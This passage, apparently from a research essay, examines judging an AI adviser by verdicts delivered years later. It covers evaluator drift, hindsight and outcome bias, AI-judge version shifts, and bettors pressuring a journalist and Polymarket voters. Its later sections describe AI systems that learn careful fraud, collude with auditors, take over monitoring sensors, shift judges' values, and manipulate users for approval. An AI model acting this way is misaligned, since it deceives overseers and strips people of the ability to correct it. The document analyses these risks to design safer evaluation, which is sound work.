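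The funder also needs time to find out whether training worked. If it retrains the adviser on its first verdicts in 2031, it must wait until 2036 for verdicts on the new adviser's recommendations. It could complete four such cycles in 20 years, while the live forecasting system that Han and colleagues built completed one a day. Funding more projects at once would produce more verdicts in each cycle, but each cycle would still take five years.

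## Judges whose standards change before they rule

Over several five-year cycles, the panel changes as well as the adviser. Experts retire, the field's priorities change, and people forget how uncertain the battery project looked at the start. Evaluator drift is a change in the judges' standards, knowledge or membership between the decision and the verdict. A funder that ignores it will credit or blame the adviser for changes in the panel.

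Suppose a 2026 panel rates the adviser's recommendation 6.5 out of 10 and a 2031 panel rates it 8.3. The 1.8-point difference could come from four sources.

| Source | Example | Does the funder want it in the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| New information about consequences | The battery material worked | Yes, this is the reason for waiting |
| Changed standards | Experts now care more about pollution | It depends on what the verdict is for |
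| Changed membership | Two strict judges have retired | No, unless the new judges represent the field better |
| Distorted memory | Judges think the success was obvious all along | No |

Replacing an AI judge with a newer version of the model is a change of judge, even if the product keeps its name.

### How an outcome changes what seems to have been likely

Hindsight bias makes past outcomes seem more predictable than they were. The classic evidence is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for three of the four groups.

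Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind that Fischhoff made, the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The British officers had learned caution from their defeats, and students who read of a British victory thought this more relevant than students who read of a Gurka victory did. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

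Some of this updating can be legitimate. As Fischhoff points out, a judge who has seen the Gurkas win two of four similar wars should raise their estimate after another Gurka victory. The panel may learn from the battery project that such materials succeed more often than anyone thought. It errs if it believes that people already knew this in 2026.

Hindsight bias is probably smaller than its reputation suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect (r = 0.17, or about a third of a standard deviation). FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but two later attempts, from 2024 and 2025, failed. FORRT's *On the psychology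 of experimental surprises* reports that Chen and colleagues also replicated a related 1977 study with 608 people and an effect of 0.40.

The bias also depends on what people are judging. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people's memories of how confident they had been before a task shifted toward how well they then did (d = 0.36, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Training did not significantly reduce this shift. Misremembered expectations are the easiest part of the bias for a funder to fix, because it can write the expectations down.

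Learning can improve judgment and distort memory at the same time. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier finding by Groß and colleagues that people who learned the true values for some objects made better estimates for new ones but misremembered their own earlier estimates. An expert who has spent five years learning about batteries may therefore judge batteries better but be less reliable about what people knew in 2026.

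### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Even a judge who knows the original odds can hold a bad result against a good decision, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated it from hindsight bias by telling people the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to give a 55-year-old man a heart operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

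The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.1). When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). Neither experiment had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so they don't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

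The effect appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count (d = 0.64). But most participants thought outcomes should count, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). These people were applying a standard they believed in, so a warning about bias would probably not change their ratings.

Baron and Hershey argue that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality, with one main exception. If the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision-maker ignored a warning. A complete record of what the adviser knew in 2026 removes most of this justification for judging by results.

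The panel therefore has to know whether it is being asked which project turned out better or whether the adviser's recommendation was sound. The outcome is the best evidence available for the first question, but if the record is complete, it should hardly matter for the second.

### Standards that form during the grading

Standards can change within a single session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" after watching nine software practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out the people and things named in 100 tweets. Five of them added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One participant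 twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable answer just to be consistent with earlier grades.

The practitioners needed criteria to grade the answers, but had to start grading to find out what those criteria were. The later criteria may not have been better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that experts added criteria after seeing a model's output, often about formatting and readability, and raises the question of whether their standards had really changed or they were only reacting to the examples. A panel that has just read about an impressive battery could easily add a criterion that favours it.

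Several newer studies measure drift by having people judge the same thing twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, taken from a recent paper in the researcher's field, appeared in both rounds without warning. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance (p = 0.12). Individual ratings were much less stable than the average, and one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be confidently distinguished from noise. The weight people gave to originality, clarity and other criteria did not change significantly.

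In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers as annoying or not, and 80 passages came up twice. One person gave the same label both times to 61 of these passages, and the other to 67. The more consistent person called 5.6% of recent passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Consistent labels on repeated passages therefore don't rule out a shift in a judge's overall standard.

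People may also settle into habits. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets, and their runs of the same label grew longer as they worked. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine. Speed doesn't seem to explain their disagreements, because they spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others. All these studies cover days or weeks, so they offer little evidence of how far a panel's standards might move in five years.

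### New judges and new versions

In the earlier example, six of ten judges chose the battery project. If two of the six retire and their replacements prefer recycling, the verdict reverses even though no judge has changed their mind.

AI judges can differ in strictness far more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 essays by Brazilian students on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model's average was 219 points above the strictest one's. On four sets of English essays, the average grades of two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale or less, while those of 11 AI models spread over 15% to 33% of it. Even after adjusting for the number of judges, strictness varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among the people. The usual check, correlation with human grades, did not reveal this, because the correlations for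 all 12 models on the Brazilian essays were between 0.47 and 0.56. Experts on a funding panel don't share the training that makes essay graders agree, so they may differ more than essay graders do.

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness changed in all five. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average grade by 133 points, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. Newer judges are not reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared models of increasing size in one family and successive releases in another. The only robust improvement was between the two smallest sizes.

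Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied a case close to the funder's, in which AI judges score machine-learning research proposals. They kept the proposals fixed and changed only the judge's version. For each version change, the table gives the share of the top 30% of proposals that dropped out of that group. Rescoring with the same version also changes which proposals make the top 30%, so the next column gives the share beyond this noise.

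| Change of judge | Top picks that changed | Part beyond ordinary noise | Main problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 12 points | The whole scale moved | Recalibrate |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 35 points | The order changed | Score everything again |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 14 points | 93% of scores were identical | Don't use the new judge |

The Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations might not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang also gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This barely narrowed the gap, which suggests that the versions differed in how they judged the proposals rather than in the facts available to them.

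### A procedure for separating the parts

The funder can measure most of these changes if it prepares in 2026.

1. Have the first panel grade about 20 old proposals, revise its rubric in light of them, and then freeze the rubric along with the graded examples.
2. Store the two proposals, the adviser's reasoning and forecast, and the evidence available at the time.
3. Choose a set of anchor cases, which are old decisions with complete files. Freeze the files, and have every later panel regrade them, mixed in with the new cases.
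4. In 2031, show half of the judges only the 2026 file and show the other half the outcome as well.
5. Ask each judge for one rating under the 2026 rubric and another under their own current standards, and report the two separately.

Grading in the first step lets the panel discover its criteria before committing to them. Freezing the anchor files matters because old projects also keep producing consequences. If the 2031 panel hears that an anchor project has since won a prize, a higher rating is no longer clear evidence of a change in standards, because the prize could explain it.

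*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests whether a falling score means that an AI product has become worse or that the AI judge has changed. It uses anchors, which are items whose content and human labels never change, so only a change in the judge can move their scores. When Li replaced one version of a Gemini judge with another, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. The common alternative, running a standard significance test after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

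A small set of anchor essays is enough to detect a large change. With 20, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100.

Hiding the outcome is difficult in a small field, where every battery expert will have heard what happened. The funder could use experts from a neighbouring field, or ask the judges to set the outcome aside. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that asking won't work, but *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more encouraging result. People who knew an outcome gave it a 58.9% chance when asked to judge in hindsight, then lowered this to 49.2% when asked to judge in foresight, a reduction about as large as the usual bias.

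A frozen rubric helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the conversation unchanged. The verdict reversed in only 17% of cases with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but this is unlikely to explain such low figures.

The funder could also freeze an AI judge if it can download the model. It can't rely on a model that a company hosts, since one of Sunkavalli's 12 judges became unavailable during the study. A judge frozen in 2026 might also have difficulty with proposals that people write with the AI of 2031. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on the answers of current models had difficulty with the answers of later ones.

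### Correcting a score with old cases

Suppose the funder has 20 anchor cases, and both panels rate them under the 2026 rubric.

| | 2026 panel | 2031 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 20 anchor cases | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Battery recommendation, outcome hidden | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Battery recommendation, outcome shown | | 8.3 |

The anchor files haven't changed, so the later panel is more lenient by 6.6 − 5.8 = 0.8 points. Subtracting this puts its ratings on the 2026 scale. The recommendation scores 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4 without the outcome and 8.3 − 0.8 = 7.5 with it. The first figure measures how sound the advice was, and it is close to the original 6.5. The second also reflects how well the project turned out. Without the correction, the funder might have reported that respect for the adviser's reasoning had grown.

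If some judges served on both panels, the funder can divide the 0.8 further. For example, half of the 2031 judges might be returning members whose average for the anchors rose from 5.8 in 2026 to 6.1, while the new members average 7.1. The returning members' standards have then moved by 0.3, and the new members add the other 0.5. The original difference of 1.8 points consists of 0.3 from changed standards, 0.5 from changed membership and 1.1 from seeing the outcome, minus an unexplained 0.1. The 1.1 still combines the effect of useful information with any hindsight and outcome bias, and the funder can't separate them using a single case.

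The correction is uncertain. If the changes in the anchors' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error with 20 anchors is 1.5/√20, or 0.34, so the panel's estimated leniency is 0.8 points, plus or minus about 0.7. With 100 anchors, the margin falls to about 0.3. In Sunkavalli's test, 100 anchors reduced the false 133-point decline between the two Claude versions to almost nothing on average. They did not remove the judges' disagreements about particular essays, and the typical error against human grades fell only from 191 points to 160.

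Zhang and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to the ratings from their 63 researchers. After the first round, they adjusted an AI system to the researchers' ratings and used it to pick the ideas for the second round. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the repeated idea's rating had also risen, by 0.44. After the correction, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the old ones. The 95% interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the experiment doesn't rule out a real improvement.

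Anchors also have to drift in the same way as the cases they correct. The repeated idea in that study came from a published paper, while the others came from an AI system. If reading a dozen AI ideas made the published one look better by comparison, the correction removed too much. With the Gemma judges, a single correction would have been wrong for almost every proposal, because the new version was stricter than the old one on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43. A funder should therefore compare the drift of weak and strong anchors before subtracting an average.

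### Whose standards should count

A panel that becomes more lenient towards everything will still rank the two projects in the same order, but a panel that changes its priorities may rank them differently. Suppose the 2031 judges agree with the 2026 judges about every fact, and rate the battery project 8 for reducing costs and 4 for its effect on the environment. They estimate that the recycling project would have earned 6 and 8.

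| Weights | Battery project | Recycling project |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 standards: 80% cost, 20% environment | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 2031 standards: 50% cost, 50% environment | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The verdict reverses once the environment counts for more than a third of the total. Anchors can reveal that this has happened, but not which weights are right.

One view is that the later standards are better. By 2031 people may have learned how much harm battery production does and heard arguments that nobody had made in 2026. Moral standards can improve too. Doctors once experimented on patients without their consent, and a judge who applied the standards common among those doctors might approve. On this view, a funder that froze its standards would train every future adviser to repeat the mistakes of 2026. Hanson's historians, who would apply the values of their own time, fit this view.

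The other view is that a decision should be judged by the standards of its time, because nobody can follow a standard that doesn't exist yet. Baron and Hershey's argument about later information supports part of this view. If nobody could have known in 2026 that a battery material was toxic, the adviser did nothing wrong by recommending it. But their argument doesn't settle the question of values, since an adviser can sometimes work out that the prevailing values are mistaken. People objected to experiments without consent while doctors were still carrying them out. Later standards also aren't always improvements, since they may reflect a fashion, a new chair of the panel, or the influence of someone with an interest in the verdict.

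The funder should choose which standards to apply according to how it will use the verdict. To decide whether the adviser did its job in 2026, it should use the 2026 standards, and count a later criticism against the adviser only if the facts and arguments behind it were available at the time. To train an adviser for decisions in 2031, it should normally use the 2031 standards, because those decisions will serve people who hold those standards. It can rescore the old cases with the new weights if the judges rated cost and environment separately. It should also ask the panel why the weights changed, because a new discovery about pollution is a better reason to retrain the adviser than a change in the panel's membership.

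The choice also affects what the original forecast meant. Suppose the adviser thought the panel's standards were 25% likely to shift towards the environment, and gave the battery project an 80% chance of being preferred without the shift and a 40% chance with it. Its honest forecast of the 2031 verdict would be 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70, but its forecast under the 2026 standards would be 80%. If the funder's question doesn't specify which standards apply, the funder can't tell whether a 70% forecast reflects doubt about the battery project or about whether the judges' standards will stay the same.

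## AI systems and interested parties that influence the later judge

If the 2031 panel cares more about pollution than the 2026 panel did, the cause may be new science or influence from somebody who wanted a different verdict. The battery team and anyone who has bet on the ruling have an interest in it, and so does the adviser if its training rewards favourable verdicts. Judge manipulation means getting a better verdict by changing the judge or the judge's evidence instead of making a better decision.

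A manipulator can change the evidence, the panel's values, or its membership. Anchor cases, the old decisions that every panel regrades, reveal only some of these changes.

| Target | How someone could help the battery project | Would anchor cases reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Persuade a laboratory to leave failed tests out of its report | No, because the anchor files stay the same |
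| The panel's values | Spend five years convincing experts that cost matters more than pollution | They would show a change in standards, but not who caused it |
| The body that rules | Get allies appointed to the panel | Only if the allies also rate the old cases differently |

The wait gives the panel more evidence, but it also gives interested parties five years to act.

### Threats over a missile report

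Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March 2026, injuring nobody. Users of the prediction market Polymarket had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, an intercepted missile didn't count, so the result depended on whether the explosion came from an intact warhead or from debris.

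Fabian (2026) reports in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* that strangers wrote to ask, politely at first, for a correction saying that Israel had intercepted the missile. Someone circulated a screenshot of a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree. A journalist at another outlet passed on the same request from an acquaintance, who admitted to betting and offered the journalist part of the winnings if Fabian made the correction. Then a sender using the name Haim threatened to kill Fabian, gave details about Fabian's family, and said that people who stood to lose $900,000 would spend at least that much to "finish" him. Fabian went to the police and did not change the report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

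Most of the money was bet after the explosion. According to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and bettors added another $7 million during the dispute. (Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million, which may count trades differently.) During the dispute nobody could change what the missile had done, so the new bets were on how the judges would rule, and the evidence was one of the few things bettors could still affect.

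According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, under the rules the "no" side would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours. Those bettors could therefore win by weakening the report of a strike, without having to prove that Israel had intercepted the missile. Fabian considered giving in because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else, but he expected the demands would then never stop.

A technician who writes up a battery test in 2029 could be in a similar position. One figure in the report may matter little to the technician but decide the panel's verdict two years later. If a trader stands to gain $900,000 from a particular verdict, altering that figure to raise the chance of that verdict by ten percentage points is worth up to $90,000 to the trader, who could therefore offer the technician a large bribe.

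The pressure on Fabian failed, and one case can't show how often such attempts succeed. Successful attempts are also less likely to become public, since neither the bettor nor the reporter would want to reveal them.

### Judges who have bet on the verdict

Polymarket sends its disputed questions to people who hold a cryptocurrency called UMA. To vote, holders must stake (deposit) their tokens. Each token counts as one vote, and the losing side forfeits part of its stake to the winning side. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, counted 354 of these votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026. Polymarket says only 0.21% of its markets needed a vote over the previous year.

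Voters can bet on the questions they decide. Devor examined a random sample of 50 disputes and found that 36 included voters with live bets on the outcome. In every case, their votes matched their bets. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) cites a lower figure from a Wall Street Journal analysis, which found a voter with a direct financial stake in about one dispute in five. The Journal also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts.

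A match between votes and bets doesn't prove dishonesty, because a person who sincerely believes the answer is no will bet on no and later vote for no. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes were too small to change any result. That may be true of the count, but large holders can also influence other voters beforehand. In one disputed market, people bet about $12 million on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. A voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "yes", and the odds of a "yes" ruling climbed as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then clarified that credible reports did not agree that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled as "no".

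*SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets that run on blockchains, explains that the voters are rewarded for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. According to the survey, this usually works because the truth is the obvious answer to agree on, but voters may abandon it if a large holder commits early to a wrong answer. Suppose a voter is certain that the answer is "no", thinks there is a 70% chance that "yes" will win, and would forfeit $10 for being on the losing side. Voting "no" would lose the voter $7 on average, while voting "yes" would lose $3. At the time of the survey, five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, which was enough to pass a ruling.

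At least one ruling seems to have been plainly wrong. It concerned a March 2025 market, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that no qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed "yes" as the answer. Another user challenged the proposal, but the final outcome was still "yes".

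### Making a false verdict unprofitable

Once the true answer is clear, contracts on the wrong answer become very cheap. An attacker who could buy five million of them at two cents each would spend $100,000. If the vote then chose the wrong answer, each contract would pay $1, and the attacker would make $4.9 million in profit.

The penalty for voting with the losing side doesn't deter an attacker with enough votes to win. Liu and colleagues point out that the winning vote defines the correct answer in this kind of system, so there is no independent standard for judging a successful attack wrong. The main deterrent is that an obvious fraud might reduce the value of the attacker's tokens. But all UMA tokens were worth only about $46 million in May 2026, and *SoK* warns that each successful attack could lower the token price and make the next attack cheaper.

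Liu and colleagues propose adding a second level, in which anyone who thinks a vote was wrong can pay a deposit and send it to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer can confiscate the stakes of those who voted for a false answer. Before each vote, the system estimates how much someone could gain from a wrong ruling and goes ahead only if an attacker would have to risk at least that much, which is $4.9 million in the example. In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, a reward of about $120 or less was enough to attract voters in 99% of the markets that the system accepted, under the middle estimate of how much work checking an answer takes.

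This design protects the vote only as well as the reviewer resists pressure. The reviewer must also be able to tell that a vote was wrong, which is feasible for a mineral deal but much harder for the battery verdict. If six experts out of ten prefer the battery project, a second panel that prefers recycling hasn't shown that any of the six were dishonest. The funder could more easily ban judges from betting on the verdict and require them to disclose shares in the companies concerned.

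### When every machine aims to look good later

Bettors pressure judges because their money depends on the ruling. Training an AI system on late verdicts can give it a similar incentive, because the training makes any behavior that earns good verdicts more likely, including influencing the judge. This can happen even if the system doesn't want money or dislike people.

AI safety researchers discuss a scenario in which judging AI systems by their results goes badly wrong, even though each system does what its training rewarded. AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and their work becomes too complicated for people to check, so people judge them by results such as profits, popular products and safe cities. In one early failure, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. In another, a factory colludes with its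 auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages that would have reported its fall.

People respond by waiting longer before they reward anything and by penalising any fraud discovered in the meantime. They also add cameras, satellites and auditors to check the other auditors. These measures work for a while, but they train the machines to avoid being caught, and eventually machines build and run most of the sensors. In the end the machines take control of the sensors without leaving a trace in any report, and every indicator looks perfect even though people have lost control.

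A small calculation shows why a longer wait helps only up to a point. Suppose an AI system earns 1 for results that look excellent and −10 if an investigation exposes a fraud before the verdict. Honest work earns 0.6 on average because real results vary. Careless fraud has a 1% chance of exposure within a year and a 60% chance within five. Careful fraud takes extra effort, which subtracts 0.2, but its chance of exposure is zero within a year and 1% within five.

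| Strategy | Average reward, verdict after one year | Average reward, verdict after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careless fraud | 0.89 | −5.60 |
| Careful fraud | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The longer wait makes careless fraud a very poor strategy, but training then favours careful fraud over honest work. Tripling the penalty to −30 would reduce the expected reward for careful fraud to 0.49, which is less than the reward for honest work. No penalty works if the chance of exposure is zero, and a capable system that influences its own auditors might bring that chance close to zero.

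The scenario assumes, rather than predicts, that every system keeps pursuing good verdicts in new situations as it did in training. Real systems might learn other goals, better or worse. The scenario also assumes that AI systems come to control most of the evidence about their own work. The battery funder can avoid that for now by paying an independent laboratory to test the material, but the funder's adviser would have much more scope to influence what the experts value.

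### The advertisement that creates satisfied customers

Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows, give an example of how a system can influence the later judge. An AI system is deciding whether to show someone an advertisement that would make them obsessed with paperclips. A person who foresees this will reject the advertisement. If the system shows it and asks the viewer for a rating years later, the viewer will be delighted with the paperclips and grateful for the advertisement.

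The viewer has no false beliefs, so better evidence wouldn't change the rating. Even an AI system that answered every question truthfully would report that the viewer loves paperclips. Training purely on hindsight would therefore reward futures whose inhabitants have come to approve of whatever the system did to them.

One remedy is to use hindsight to learn about consequences and foresight to choose between them:

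1. The AI system tries actions, observes the results, and learns to predict what will happen.
2. For a new decision, it predicts the consequences of each option.
3. A person compares the predictions before anyone acts.
4. Training makes the system more likely to choose the option that the person prefers.

In symbols, let f(a) be the predicted consequences of action a. The foresight version chooses the action with the highest

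H_now(f(a)),

where H_now is the evaluation by today's judge. Pure hindsight instead rewards the action with the highest

H_a(what happened after a),

where H_a is the evaluation by the judge as they are after the action. The action appears twice in the second formula, because it affects both the world and the person judging it. The system can therefore raise its score by improving the world or by making the judge easier to please.

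### How foresight can turn back into hindsight

A person who compares predictions before anyone acts can still end up relying on a later judge. Suppose the predictions show a society with unfamiliar technologies, beliefs and customs. A judge from 2026 may not be able to tell whether its people are happy because life is good or because somebody manipulated them. If the judge then chooses the future whose inhabitants seem happiest, the decision again depends on people whom the AI system may have influenced.

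The same thing happens if the system predicts only what later people will report. If the battery adviser predicts that "the 2031 panel will praise the project", today's evaluator learns nothing about whether the panel will have good reasons. If the adviser instead predicts that the battery will cost 20% less per unit and lose 3% of its capacity in a year, the evaluator can decide how much that matters. Predictions of measurements, images and ordinary events are therefore safer than predictions of opinions, but someone still has to make sure the measurements are genuine.

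Evaluating an unfamiliar future also takes more skill than saying whether one likes living in it. Using a judge from 2026 avoids later manipulation, but it gives up the knowledge that was the reason for waiting until 2031.

### Decoupled feedback

Decoupled feedback on an action comes from a judge whom the action's consequences don't affect. The judge can be someone who rates the action's predicted consequences in advance, or someone who lives later but whom the action never reached. For example, if an action would lead everyone to collect paperclips, feedback is decoupled when someone outside that future judges whether it would be good, but not when the collectors are asked whether they are happy with their paperclips.

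Decoupling removes the reward for changing the judge's values, because the person whose values change no longer gives the score. But the adviser can still be rewarded for false evidence. If the adviser fakes the laboratory results, an outside judge who reads them will reach the same wrong conclusion as everyone else. The funder therefore needs genuine evidence as well as a judge whom the adviser hasn't influenced.

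Asking later people about futures other than their own doesn't fully solve the problem of expertise. Experts in 2031 know more than experts in 2026, but they would still have to rely on a description to imagine a world in which the funder chose recycling, much as today's evaluators have to imagine 2031.

One proposal for evaluating life in 2031 is to have people judge one year ahead at a time. People in 2026 consider only whether 2027 looks good, including whether the people of 2027 will still be healthy, well informed and free to think for themselves. If it does, the people of 2027 evaluate 2028, and so on, until people in 2030 decide whether 2031 looks good. Each group judges only a world close to its own, as people already do when they plan the next year.

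Supporters add that the judges wouldn't have to recognise every manipulative act, because they could decide in advance which influences they welcome, such as ordinary conversation with friends, and keep the others out while they think. This could be hard because people also learn from public debate, where competing groups may all use AI to persuade. The proposal also assumes that AI systems can protect people well enough that they can take their time.

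Judges can still accept a change if it is made gradually. In the previous example, the panel's verdict reversed once the environment counted for more than a third of the total. Suppose the adviser wants the environment's weight to rise from 20% to 50%, and each year's judges would object to any change of more than ten percentage points.

| Year | Weight on the environment | Change from the previous year | Project the panel prefers |
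|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | | Battery |
| 2027 | 26% | 6 points | Battery |
| 2028 | 32% | 6 points | Battery |
| 2029 | 38% | 6 points | Recycling |
| 2030 | 44% | 6 points | Recycling |
| 2031 | 50% | 6 points | Recycling |

No group objects, although the judges of 2026 would have rejected the whole change if they had seen it at once. Supporters reply that ordinary life has the same weakness, since people always leave next year's decisions to their future selves. This is fair when nobody is steering the changes. Changes with unrelated causes would partly cancel out, but an AI system with a stake in the result could aim for many small changes in one direction.

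### Reward functions that the agent can influence

Standard reinforcement learning keeps the reward function fixed. To describe a judge whose standards can change, let θ stand for those standards. The reward for action a is then r(a; θ), and the action also affects the judge's next θ. This is called an influenceable reward function. Two states are enough to show the problem it creates.

Suppose the panel is either neutral or enthusiastic about batteries, and starts out neutral. Each year, the adviser either reports evenly on both projects or promotes the battery project. Reporting leaves the panel's attitude unchanged, while a year of promotion makes a neutral panel enthusiastic from the next year on. At the end of each year, the panel rates the adviser's work out of ten, before any change in its standards.

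| Adviser's action | Rating by a neutral panel | Rating by an enthusiastic panel |
|---|---|---|
| Report evenly | 6 | 5 |
| Promote batteries | 2 | 9 |

Reporting for five years earns 5 × 6 = 30. Promotion earns 2 in the first year, while the panel is still neutral, and 9 in each of the next four, for a total of 38. An algorithm that maximises the sum of the ratings will therefore learn to promote batteries, although the panel disliked this at the start. Which policy counts as better depends on whose standards the calculation uses.

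| Standards that count | Five years of reporting | Five years of promotion | Policy that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's original standards | 30 | 10 | Reporting |
| The standards it holds each year | 30 | 38 | Promotion |
| The standards it holds at the end | 30 | 45 | Promotion |

The better choice also depends on the length of the period. Reporting wins by 6 to 2 over one year and by 12 to 11 over two, but promotion wins by 20 to 18 over three. The benefits of changing the judge take time to arrive, so a system that training rewards only for the next year or two has no reason to do it, whereas a late verdict rewards the system for the whole period.

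Using the original standards prevents the manipulation, but it has a serious drawback. Suppose the second state were "understands how batteries work" instead of "enthusiastic about batteries", and the adviser could offer a demanding course. The panel might rate the course 2 at first and 9 once its members could follow it. These ratings are the same as in the promotion case, so a rule that blocks the promotion would also block the course.

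Another option is to use the standards the panel would have reached without the adviser. This allows for new science and public debate while removing the adviser's influence. But it treats good teaching by the adviser as a distortion, and nobody can observe what the panel would otherwise have believed. Ratings alone can't separate teaching from manipulation, so the funder also has to look at how the judges changed their minds.

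### Models trained for a thumbs-up

Training on people's approval has produced manipulation in experiments. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on one such study, describes language models that learned from thumbs-up feedback and developed what the talk calls "pretty extreme forms of strategic deception and manipulation". In one example, a model planned in its reasoning to make something sound "like a necessary evil", discourage the user from quitting, and leave out the negative consequences.

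According to the talk, training rewards whatever produces positive feedback, including tricks. This is reward hacking in which the model changes the rater instead of exploiting a software fault.

The experiment concerns immediate user approval. It shows that a model can learn to influence its judge when training rewards this, which is the basic assumption behind the argument about hindsight. It doesn't show that a model would spend years changing an expert panel's values. That would be harder to learn, because training would have to connect a favourable verdict with thousands of small acts of persuasion years earlier.

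AI systems can influence people. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen presents research by the UK's AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants, in which an AI system counts as influencing someone if it leads them to believe or do something they otherwise wouldn't. Gausen also argues that training on short-term preferences may favour behaviour that seems helpful at first but harms users over time, and notes that emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. This is an argument for measuring effects later, although doing so creates its own incentive to influence people.

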